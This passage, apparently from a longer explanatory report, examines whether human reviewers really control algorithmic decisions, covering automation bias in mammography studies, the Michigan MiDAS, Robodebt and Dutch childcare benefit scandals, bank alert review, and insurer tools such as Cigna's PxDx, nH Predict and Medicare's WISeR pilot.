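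Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that residents keep their independence when they classify a case but give it up when they decide what to do. They say that the opposite combination, a wrong category with the right next step, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations, but this doesn't fit their totals. Residents chose the right next step in 101 of the 150 readings, and at most 75 of these can also have had the right category. That leaves at least 26 readings, or 17%, with the wrong category and the right next step. The 18 readings are still worrying, but the claim that classification is the safer step needs better evidence.

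The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The median fell from 5 for sound estimates to 1 for wrong ones among advanced residents, but only from 4 to 3 among early-stage residents. The early-stage residents seem to have doubted the wrong estimates, but often not strongly enough to overrule the software.

Software can also make people more certain without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, cited by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, ten residents read mammograms alone and then with AI. The AI changed the category they assigned in 9.7% of readings and changed their confidence, usually upwards, in 19.2%. When only their confidence changed, they gave trust in the AI as the reason in 83.4% of cases. This extra confidence would be misplaced whenever the resident and the software had made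 the same mistake.

### What test sets can't show about practice

In the experiments, the software was wrong far more often than a usable product would be. Dratsch's simulated system was wrong in 30% of the test cases, Taib and colleagues chose cases so that the real software was wrong in 47%, and half of the risk estimates the residents saw were wrong. Researchers need frequent errors because, if a tool made one serious mistake in 1,000 records, each participant would have to read thousands of records before anyone could measure how people respond to its mistakes.

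The mix of cases nevertheless affects whether relying on the software is a good idea. In Taib and colleagues' test set, the software found no cancer in 20 women, but 14 of them had it. A reader was therefore usually wrong to relax when she saw no mark. In ordinary screening, the same habit would almost always lead to the right answer and would save time for harder cases.

We also can't get a tool's overall effect from the drop in sensitivity on the cancers it misses. As a rough calculation, suppose that readers find 32 percentage points fewer of those cancers, as the median readers did in the eye-tracking study. To break even, they must find more of the cancers that the software does flag. If it flags a share s of all cancers, the required gain is 32 × (1 − s) ÷ s percentage points:

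| Share of cancers that the software flags | Gain needed among flagged cancers |
|---|---|
| 65%, as in the test set | 17 points |
| 80% | 8 points |
| 90% | 4 points |

The same automation bias could therefore make a poor tool harmful but leave a good one beneficial. The calculation counts each cancer equally and ignores false alarms, so it isn't enough to decide whether a programme should adopt a tool. But it helps explain how there could be a large loss in the eye-tracking study and a higher detection rate in PRAIM.

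Experiments may also underestimate the problem. Volunteers who know researchers are testing them, and who see cancer in every second or third case, are probably more alert than a radiologist near the end of a long list of normal scans. Sossavi and colleagues warn for this reason that their correction rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary screening. But a radiologist who knows a real woman may have cancer has more reason to look carefully than a volunteer. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a similar argument for studying hotline workers on the job, who may respond differently to an invented call than to a real allegation of child abuse.

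Trust takes time to develop, and most experiments are short. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had seen ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, while a radiologist in routine screening may have seen thousands. Taib and colleagues list their readers' limited experience with AI as a weakness of their study, and the PRAIM researchers say their data come from a learning phase. More practice could help radiologists recognise a tool's typical mistakes, or it could lead them to stop checking for mistakes. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a tool performing well might overlook a change after an update to the tool or the mammography machine.

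## What did human review do in fraud detection?

Unlike researchers who plant the errors in an experiment, an agency looking for fraud usually doesn't know which recommendations are wrong unless a court, an auditor or a public inquiry makes it reopen old cases. That has happened in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, where governments wrongly accused or billed very large numbers of people.

Some of the faults in these cases did not come from review. An agency can set a bad rule, such as treating every unanswered letter as fraud. A model trained on past cases can give high scores to the wrong people. A reviewer can also approve a decision that the available evidence should have led her to reject. More careful reading mainly helps with this last kind of mistake. Rules are still more common than models. In the *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, 48% of organisations used automated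 red flags or business rules to look for fraud, about twice the share that used AI or machine learning.

### Michigan: investigators who applied the computer's rules

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in about 2013. The state was short of money after the recession, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to an explainer by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

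A 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS worked. The system compared the wages employers reported with those claimants declared. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, which she had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. MiDAS had no way to determine a claimant's intent, but if she didn't answer, it recorded that she had knowingly misled the agency. If she did answer, some of the multiple-choice options also led to a finding of fraud, even when she stated that she hadn't meant to give false information.

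MiDAS then issued a notice demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If she didn't appeal or pay, the agency took her tax refunds and then part of her wages. The software followed "logic trees", fixed sequences of questions that the agency had written, so it didn't need machine learning. The judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and later reviewed nearly two years of them. It published the totals in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

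| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 34,000 withdrawn accusations in the automated cases and 10,000 in the others. A higher, better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In another early batch, staff rechecked 7,328 flagged cases and upheld 582, or about 8%, according to FOX 17 (2015).

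The agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random, and the investigated cases may have been stronger to begin with, so we can't conclude that investigators prevented about half of the errors. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. That difference mattered a great deal to claimants facing a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.

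Investigators were involved in 22,589 cases, but the agency later withdrew 44% of the accusations in those cases. An interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), offers the best clue to why. By then the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases that had some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of those reversals, it had originally averaged a claimant's wages for a whole quarter over the weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would seem to have been earning in March. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

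This was a bad rule, and investigators who followed it correctly reached wrong answers. Of the other 9,500 cases, the agency reversed about 1,900, or 20%. Some of these look more like failures of review. In 15% of all reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and got new information, and in 5% there had been no overpayment, so there couldn't have been fraud. An investigator might have discovered these problems by making a phone call or checking the sums. The wage cases were harder to put right because the agency needed a weekly breakdown from the employer, and it says employers often didn't supply one.

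### Whose decision was it?

The claimants in *Cahoo* sued two companies that had worked on MiDAS. The companies answered that human examiners had decided at least four of the five cases, so the claimants couldn't blame automation. (A Dutch court had to consider how much human involvement was real when Uber drivers challenged accusations of fraud.)

An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud decisions about one claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the agency's own log in MiDAS, which had a name beside each step in a case, had "batch" beside the steps that decided and closed her cases. "Batch" meant that the software had taken the step. These steps took place within seconds of each other between 8 pm and 1 am.

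The log in Michelle Davison's case supports the companies, because employees' names appear beside every step but one. The agency posted a questionnaire to an address where she says she no longer lived, and its first notice of a decision came back undelivered. She phoned in December 2014 and gave a new address, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. In January the agency found that she had committed fraud. She learned of the finding when the agency took her tax refund, and she won a late appeal in 2017. Several people had handled the file, but apparently none of them asked whether she had seen the questionnaire.

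The judge decided that it didn't matter whether employees or software had made each decision, because both used the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant didn't reply. He was only deciding whether the case could go ahead, so this isn't a final verdict on the companies. But his reasoning is a fair description of nominal sign-off, since an examiner who followed the instructions could not have reached a different result.

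CSG, a consulting firm and one of the two companies in the lawsuit, had suggested a different design to the agency, in which MiDAS would only recommend decisions and an examiner would make them. An examiner could have rejected a recommendation, but only with a manager's approval. That would have made disagreeing slower than agreeing, which critics also say about the form in the Home Office's IPIC tool.

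CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to make a finding of fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants. That reluctance may have let some real fraud through, but it was also one of the few protections in the old process for people who had made an honest mistake.

Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. In 2026 it began using an AI tool that helps employees check food-aid cases line by line before the state pays, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A new federal law makes states cover part of the cost of this aid based on their payment error rates, so Michigan has a financial reason to catch mistakes early. Correcting a mistake before payment is far less harmful than imposing a fraud penalty two years later, provided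 the employee can check the evidence and reject the tool's proposal.

### Robodebt: the recipient has to prove the computer wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and relied on much the same averaging of wages. The Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, described the earlier process in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The government had compared welfare records with tax records for years. Officers picked about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required employers to provide details of what they had paid and when.

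Under Robodebt, the government told welfare recipients how much income their employers had reported for a period and asked them to explain any discrepancy online. If someone didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period and calculated a debt. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, the same number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

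Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. Her income for the year is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. She truthfully reported earning nothing from January onwards, but the system would count A$500 in each of those fortnights. If benefits are reduced for fortnightly income above, say, A$300, the system would calculate a debt for months in which she had no wages. The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, so the calculation was unlawful as well as wrong.

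To disprove the debt, the student would need her old payslips. The scheme went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and many former recipients had moved and never saw the notice. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. The department could therefore expect most debts to be based on averages. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of everyone who had been through the online system.

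*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters and told compliance officers to direct people back to the website. The student was therefore unlikely to reach an officer who might have spotted her missing job.

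The process that Robodebt replaced protected people because officers had a duty to find out what each person had actually earned, and the legal power to get the answer from employers. In a manual version that the department ran in 2015, staff handled the cases but still used averaged tax figures to raise a debt when nobody replied. Officers who had to accept averages would have raised the same debts as the automated system. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* was therefore only partly right to say "There should have been a human in the loop".

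Some outside reviewers caught the error. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals from recipients, repeatedly set debts aside because average income can't prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. The department obtained other evidence for those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

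In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved a new settlement with A$475 million in compensation. According to the judgment, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected around A$751 million of it.

Those figures measure unlawful debts, and some of the 433,000 people probably did owe something. The class action also included about 202,000 people who got nothing from an earlier settlement. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that officials had assessed these people's debts from payslips, bank statements and other information the people had provided, and the judge thought their claims weak. So comparing tax and welfare records could be a reasonable way to choose which files to open, but the department was wrong to treat a discrepancy as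 proof of a debt.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. That seems a better remedy for a faulty formula than asking thousands of officers to notice it one file at a time.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair: a high score without reasons

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for childcare benefit by the risk that they were wrong or fraudulent. Officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International described the process in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and not being one raised the score. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

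The official who received a high-scoring file got no explanation of the score. She could read the application and ask the parents for documents, but she couldn't tell whether the score was high because of a suspicious number of childcare hours or because of nationality. So she couldn't judge how much the score added to what she could see, and she wouldn't have discovered the discrimination from her own cases.

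Some of the harm came from people's decisions rather than the model. The tax authority took an all-or-nothing approach to repayment, so a parent who hadn't paid a small part of the childcare costs, or couldn't document paying it, might have to repay a full year's benefits. The courts supported this strict rule until 2019. In one well-known case, officials suspected a childminding agency and stopped the payments of more than 200 families who used it. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

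Even an official who recognised that a score was misleading would have had limited power to help, because if she found a missing receipt, the repayment rule could still ruin the family financially.

### Do officials defer to an algorithm?

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested two explanations for mistakes like these. Officials might defer to algorithms in general, even when other evidence contradicts them, or they might follow the advice selectively, when it fits a stereotype they already hold.

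The researchers ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people made a decision with the help of a prediction. Some participants believed that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the prediction no more often when they believed it came from an algorithm, so the results showed no special tendency to defer to machines. But participants in the second experiment were more likely to follow a negative prediction about someone from an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

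The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants. They didn't defer to the algorithm more than to the expert either, and they didn't selectively follow advice that matched stereotypes. The evidence that people apply algorithmic advice in a prejudiced way comes from the second experiment, whose participants weren't a sample of civil servants, so this work doesn't prove that officials do so. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits affair, which had been in the news shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and everyone else.

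The comparison with a human expert also limits the first result, because participants could have trusted both sources too much and the researchers would still have found no difference. For an agency, it hardly matters whether an official approves a wrong refusal because she trusts computers or because she trusts advice in general. Selective following would be more troublesome in a benefits office, because the official would override the software often enough to look independent while leaving its errors about minorities in place.

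### The UK's model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, which they repay later. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag advance requests that may be fraudulent, and staff check the flagged requests. The department says a caseworker looks at all the available information and makes the final decision.

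In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported on an internal fairness analysis from that February, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request. The analysis found that the model had wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others, with a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not analysed several other characteristics, including race and sex. The department said the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a person decides every case.

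Human review can reduce this harm, but the assurance overstates its effect. If staff correctly clear every honest claimant, no group will lose more advances than another. But people the model wrongly flags still have to wait for the check, and they asked for the money because they couldn't wait five weeks. Staff also can't even out who gets flagged, because the model flags claims before staff open a file.

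A statistically significant disparity could be small in practice. To support its assurance, the department would have to publish, for each group, how many flagged requests staff approved, how many they wrongly refused and how long honest claimants waited. Without those figures, it is hard to know whether caseworkers are correcting the model's unfairness or just processing its results.

### Banks: closing millions of alerts

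Bank staff are much freer to disagree with the software. US banks monitor transactions for signs of money laundering, and an analyst decides whether each alert has an innocent explanation. If she still finds the activity suspicious, the bank generally has 30 days to report it to FinCEN, the financial crime unit of the US Treasury.

*Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 report by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one report for every 25 alerts. The share of alerts that led to a report may differ, because one report can cover several alerts and some reports start with an employee's suspicion. The banks also wanted lighter rules, so they had an interest in showing how much effort was wasted. But a high share of false alerts is expected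 when the problem being screened for is rare.

An alert counts as false here if an analyst closed it, rightly or wrongly. A report doesn't prove a crime, and the median bank in the survey heard back from law enforcement about only 4% of its reports.

Someone has to have the authority to close an alert. Under the manual that US bank examiners use, the decision to file a report is a subjective judgement. A person or committee at the bank should have the authority to make the final choice, and examiners should look at how the bank decides instead of second-guessing each case. That gives the reviewer more real control than a Michigan examiner had. Ignoring an alert also doesn't by itself cause the customer to be reported, whereas ignoring a questionnaire from MiDAS led to a fraud penalty.

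Bank analysts may close alerts too easily. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators confirmed that banks don't have to document a decision not to file a report. Skipping this documentation saves a great deal of writing when most alerts are harmless. However, it leaves managers with less evidence for checking later whether analysts dismissed real money laundering, and the software learns less from the analysts' reasons.

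Analysts may also not know why the software raised an alert. In the anti-fraud survey, which covered banks and many other organisations, only 6% of respondents felt completely confident explaining how AI or machine-learning models make anti-fraud decisions, and 18% of organisations tested their models for bias. The survey also found that 29% automate routine investigation tasks, which can leave analysts with less evidence of their own.

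### Amsterdam stops its pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid the mistakes of the childcare benefits affair with a model called Smart Check, which was meant to flag welfare applications that needed further investigation. The city hoped it would be fairer than its caseworkers and lead to fewer needless investigations. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the project in June 2025.

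The city left nationality, gender and age out of the model and chose a type of model whose scores people could trace to particular inputs. In tests on past cases, the first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. Leaving out nationality hadn't prevented this because other details in an application can partly stand in for it. The team then adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data, which reduced the gap.

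In 2023 Amsterdam tried the adjusted model on real applications, with caseworkers still responsible for the investigations. New biases appeared against Dutch nationals and women. The model also did no better than the caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The city ended the project despite having spent years and a good deal of money on it.

The city found these problems because it had decided in advance which groups to compare, counted the incorrect flags in each group, and measured the model against the caseworkers' usual results. The people running the pilot also had the authority to stop it, and did so before the model became part of routine work.

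Going back to caseworkers doesn't guarantee fairness, since they have their own biases and keep less consistent records of why they chose a file. Amsterdam had promised that its model, Smart Check, would be fairer and more accurate than caseworkers, but the pilot showed neither.

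## Who decides when an insurer's software questions a treatment?

Fraud software mostly looks for people who have given false information. A health insurer's software can also flag a treatment that a doctor honestly recommends, because insurers pay only for care they consider medically necessary.

Insurers decide whether to pay for a treatment either before the patient has it, in prior authorisation (also called pre-approval), or afterwards, in claim review. A wrong refusal in claim review leaves someone with a bill, but a wrong refusal of prior authorisation can leave the patient without the treatment.

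Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds, according to Rucker, Miller and Armstrong's investigation of the insurer Cigna. A clerk can confirm that a policy has expired, but overruling a doctor who ordered a scan takes medical knowledge. The requirement protects patients only if the insurer's doctor actually considers their cases. California also has a newer law on medical denials that involve AI.

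### PxDx: 1.2 seconds per denial

In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of a Cigna system called PxDx, which compared the codes on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. Cigna could automatically approve claims that matched the list, while the others could go into batches of denials that a company doctor signed without opening the patients' files. Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims* quotes a former Cigna doctor from the investigation: "We literally click and submit." The doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

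According to Cigna's internal records, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at that speed. If these figures are right, the signatures were a formality, since nobody can read a patient's notes in 1.2 seconds. Any medical judgement came from the people who compiled the list, who had never seen the patients' files either.

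Cigna says it uses the technology to verify codes, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. The company also said that PxDx let it pay doctors quickly and gave its own doctors more time for complex reviews. It said a denial shouldn't cost patients anything extra if they had used a provider in its network. In an interview carried by the broadcaster OPB, Maya Miller, one of the reporters, agreed that Cigna approved some claims automatically, but said the investigation was about the ones it denied.

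Comparing codes is simple enough that Cigna wouldn't have needed AI to do it, but that simplicity makes the doctor's reading more important, because a pair of codes doesn't show why a particular patient needed an unusual test. Cigna's argument about time is stronger. At four minutes per claim, its doctors would have needed 20,000 hours for the 300,000 denials, and might have spent many of those hours on billing mistakes. Letting software reject such claims could be sensible, but then a doctor isn't making the decision, even though the signature implies one is.

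In early 2022, Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes as the time for deciding a prior authorisation request, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by the doctors' group PNHP. Debby Day, a former medical director at Cigna, recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do a good job that quickly. So some of Cigna's doctors felt they lacked the time for real control even when they handled cases one at a time.

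Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. They argue that PxDx violates the state's requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Cigna was still fighting a lawsuit over PxDx in 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry.

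### nH Predict: when a prediction becomes a target

The UnitedHealth lawsuit is about how long the company pays for rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Its subsidiary naviHealth built a tool called nH Predict, which compares a new patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued in November 2023.

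An estimate like this can help a nursing home plan a discharge. But even if the tool correctly predicted the median stay for patients like Lokken, half of them would need longer, and someone has to examine the patient to find out whether he is one of them.

The most important allegation therefore concerns the employees who worked with the prediction. According to naviHealth documents described by HEALTH CARE un-covered, the company set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, an employee would have had about five hours of discretion over a stay predicted to last 20 days. If it applied to her average across patients, she could have kept one patient longer only by sending others home sooner.

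UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. That could be true even if the allegation is too. An employee might make every decision herself and still follow the prediction because departing from it could damage her career. To settle the argument, we would need to know how often employees extended stays beyond the prediction, and what happened to those who did so repeatedly.

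The courts haven't decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let the families pursue their claim that UnitedHealth broke its contractual promises about how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information about how it had built nH Predict, whether it designed the tool to replace doctors, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. The families have since been seeking permission to sue on behalf of a larger class of patients. Humana, another insurer that used the tool, faces a similar case.

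### What a successful appeal proves

The "90% error rate" that many people online attribute to nH Predict comes from the Lokken complaint, which alleges that about 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so out of 10,000 denials, patients would have appealed about 20 and won about 18. The appeals don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

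Two invented insurers show how little the reversal rate reveals. Suppose that appeals always reach the right answer:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong denials | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 100 | 100 |
| Appeals against correct denials | 25 | 25 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 80% | 80% |

At Insurer A, patients with good cases are far more likely to appeal than those with weak ones. At Insurer B, all patients are equally likely to appeal, and most of those with good cases give up. The two insurers have identical appeal statistics, even though Insurer B makes eight times as many mistakes.

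The same problem affects the figures for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many people choose over traditional Medicare. In 2023 these plans denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. The appeals therefore reversed just over 300,000 denials, or nearly 10% of the total. The share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to about 98%, if none of them was.

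The reversals can still suggest a minimum number of mistaken denials, and 300,000 patients is a lot. But a reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. A doctor may have added a test result missing from the original request, or the insurer may have decided that a small claim wasn't worth contesting. A failed appeal also doesn't prove that the denial was right.

Comparisons between companies are also difficult. Federal investigators found that about 95% of appeals over denied nursing-home stays succeeded, and 97% when naviHealth had processed the request, but the difference could easily come from which patients appealed. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a House committee, made a suitably cautious argument about PxDx in a letter described by ProPublica. She noted that about 80% of appeals against prior authorisation denials had succeeded, and said that if this was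 typical of Cigna's commercial plans, patients were probably paying for care the company should have covered.

The random audit described earlier for cleared claims would also work for denials, including those that nobody appealed. The clinicians judging the denials would need to see each file as the first reviewer saw it, so that they didn't fault her for missing evidence that was added later.

### WISeR: how the contractors earn money

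Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the pilot, private companies use AI and clinicians to review requests for certain treatments, such as steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

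The case for more checking is serious. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, an otherwise critical article, Yaver (2026) acknowledges that traditional Medicare gives doctors a reason to order too many services because it pays for each one. Unnecessary treatment can also hurt people. The official notice of the pilot, *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (Federal Register, 2025), cites an estimate that treatment by providers who were later prosecuted contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

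CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the procedure. A doctor can request approval in advance and should normally get an answer within three days. She can also treat the patient first, but then the WISeR contractor reviews the medical notes before Medicare pays. If the contractor rejects a request, she can resubmit it as often as she likes and ask to speak to one of the contractor's clinicians. She can also treat the patient anyway, but Medicare will then deny the claim. She or the patient can use the formal appeals process only after that denial.

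Before a contractor rejects a request on medical grounds, one of its clinicians must review the request and confirm that it doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. The guide has no such step for approvals. Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* contrasts this claim with an estimate that only 62% of Texas requests were approved at the first attempt.

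The 62% is consistent with Cohere's account, because clinicians may have rejected the rest. But if the software approves the clear cases, a clinician knows it didn't approve any of the requests she reviews. That is some evidence against each request, and automation bias could lead her to give that evidence too much weight.

The contractor's pay adds another pressure. It earns nothing for an approval. For a rejected request, the formula is:

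payment = average Medicare cost × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount removes savings that Medicare's regular contractors would have made anyway. Suppose a procedure costs Medicare $2,000 on average and the discount is 10%. A contractor with the highest quality rating earns $450 for rejecting a request, and one with the lowest rating earns $405.

The contractor loses the $450 if Medicare pays for the treatment after a successful appeal. If CMS has already paid the fee, it takes the money back. This safeguard works only if the doctor treats the patient without approval and then wins the appeal. The contractor also loses the fee if it approves a resubmission made within 120 days of the first decision, so it has a financial interest in rejecting the second request too.

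If patients give up or pay for the treatment themselves, the contractor can keep the fee. *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026) includes the account of Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old from Seattle, who says he offered to pay for a steroid injection after repeated denials. Richard Badalamente, 88, went from one cane to two and then to a walker while his doctor sought approval from Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington. Virtix eventually approved the injection, and he had it in late April, nearly three months after the first request. Under the guide's rules, Virtix should have earned nothing for its original denial, but the rules don't compensate patients for the wait.

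A contractor also pays no fine when a denial is reversed, though it loses the fee. In the example, a denial that the contractor expected to have a 90% chance of reversal would still be worth $45 on average, minus the cost of handling the dispute. The quality rating discourages such denials, because it depends partly on accuracy and affects every payment in a quarter. A contractor that dropped from the highest rating to the lowest would need about 11% more paid denials to earn the same amount. CMS can also demand corrections and withhold money.

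A private insurer paying from its own funds keeps the whole saving from a denial, so the 25% share isn't unusually large. But the regular Medicare contractors receive only the cost of their reviews, so WISeR brings into traditional Medicare an incentive that was already common outside it. The company receives the fee, and whether the fee affects a clinician's judgement depends on how the company pays and supervises her. The alleged 1% target at naviHealth shows how an employer could pass such pressure on.

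CMS also lets doctors earn an exemption from review if the contractor approves at least 90% of their requests, with a minimum of ten requests. The National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) predicts that many will struggle to reach 90%, given the 62% in Texas.

### Did the government hand over the decision?

In May 2026 the congressional auditor GAO ruled that CMS should have submitted the WISeR notice to Congress before the pilot began. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports GAO's conclusion that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the companies. According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the regular contractor still issues the formal payment decision, but bases it on what the WISeR contractor decided. The health department had argued that the notice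 was only guidance and that the pilot didn't change what Medicare covers.

GAO's finding is about which organisation decides. The regular contractors are themselves private health insurers, so the authority moved from one set of companies to another, which doesn't prove that it moved from people to software. But the regular contractor's decision doesn't protect against a careless WISeR review, because the contractor doesn't judge the case again.

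Congress hasn't stopped the WISeR pilot. In July 2026 the Senate voted along party lines to defeat an attempt to end it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot a month earlier, but the bill stalled. A stopgap spending law, which expires on 11 December 2026, then kept the pilot running. Funding after that depends on the next spending law, which could include the ban.

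### What the released records leave out

*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of WISeR records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS. Two contractors rejected more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix rejected more than it approved. These rejections may reflect bad decisions, but contractors can also reject requests for missing paperwork, and Virtix says some doctors leave out necessary documents.

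In Ohio, the contractor Innovaccer warned before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Neither a clinician nor AI would have judged those requests.

On 27 October 2026 EFF's lawsuit produced letters that CMS had sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. Hanson reports the complaints and the replies:

| Contractor | Complaint from CMS | Contractor's reply |
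|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases had no decision letter, some after 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters at all | It had joined late; the problems were technical and didn't affect clinical review |
| Virtix, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions | No written reply in the release |
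| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal had missed an extended deadline | No written reply in the release |

Most of these complaints are about delays, and Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care. But the delays may still have been harmful. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals said patients were waiting four to eight weeks for approval of procedures that they had previously completed in about two.

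The blank letters are the most relevant to human judgement. CMS requires a detailed explanation of each rejection, and without one, a doctor can't tell what to correct or argue against. A blank letter also doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the request.

The released records don't show how long clinicians spent on each denial or how often they disagreed with the software. Little is known about the AI, so even a high rate of agreement would be hard to interpret. One clinician could have signed 20,000 denials in under seven hours at Cigna's reported speed of 1.2 seconds each, whereas spending ten minutes on each would have taken six or seven clinicians three months of full-time work. CMS's guide sets no minimum time for the review, so a contractor could claim at either speed that a clinician had reviewed every denial.

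## How can the reviewer's contribution be measured, and does it improve the decision?

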